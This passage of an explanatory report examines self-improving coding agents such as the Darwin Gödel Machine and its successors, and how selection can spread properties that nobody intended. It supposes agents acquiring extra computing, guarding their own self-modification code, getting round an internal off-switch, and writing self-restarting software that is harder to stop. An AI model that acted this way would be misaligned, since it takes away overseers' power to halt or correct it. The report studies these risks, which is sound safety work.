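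The improvements carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. When the researchers replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to its descendants. Scores in that version rose at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the later agents in the main run had become better at making changes as well as at coding.

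The machine combines optimisation by prediction with optimisation by selection. A parent that reads its logs and proposes a feature appears to predict the effect of changing its code, so this report does not count it as a non-consequentialist algorithm. The outer loop gives more offspring to agents that score well, whatever the reason, without predicting the effects of any change. It can therefore spread properties that no parent proposed and no researcher requested.

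One candidate is the amount of computing an agent uses. The agents came to attempt a task several times and have another language model choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues rightly present this as an improvement, but it must use more computing per task than a single attempt by the same agent. If the score counts only solved tasks, it does not discourage the extra use. This is close to Yudkowsky's example of a habit of acquiring computing power. However, the parent agents may well have predicted that extra attempts would help, so the case does not show that the habit can arise without foresight. The researchers put a strict time limit on every run, which stops the habit from growing indefinitely.

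The ability to edit code is a clearer case of an internal property that the outer loop preserves. An agent that breaks its own editing tool drops out at step 6, even if the damage was accidental, so the surviving agents can all modify themselves. The loop preserves this ability even if no agent values it, much as the server in the earlier example spread programs that had no timeout.

Jeff Clune, one of the machine's designers, showed in experiments in Avida that selection can favour too little mutation when the benefits take time to appear. The machine's archive addresses this problem by keeping even low-scoring agents and letting them have offspring, so a line that gets worse for a while can recover. The best SWE-bench agent came from a line whose score had dipped twice. A version that kept only its latest working agent did less well, because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

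*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its clade, a biologist's term for an individual and all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can do well if its descendants improve. This directly favours agents that are good at producing better versions of themselves, and is the kind of second-order selection that Barnett and colleagues had to create artificially in bacteria. Live-SWE-Agent uses no population and changes its own tools while it works on a problem.

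The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot edit its outer loop, which picks parents and decides what to discard. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A change to that procedure affects every later change, which is why Omohundro expected careful systems to guard their own code. Whether these systems do so is an empirical question, and coding scores don't measure it.

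Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, which worked in isolated environments and mostly made changes related to coding. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the self-modification loop could strengthen unsafe tendencies over many generations. One of their suggestions is to give such a system a part that it cannot modify and that can halt the rest. This internal off-switch would work only as long as the agent could not find another way to make it ineffective.

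Language models also write code for their successors outside such experiments. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This does not mean that Claude decides how to train the next model, but a model that writes the software for training and testing could influence its successor without intending to. Suppose it tends to write programs that restart themselves after an interruption, because such programs passed more tests during its training. If reviewers accept this code because it passes more tests, the next model may run on software that is harder to stop, even though neither model has reasoned about shutdown.
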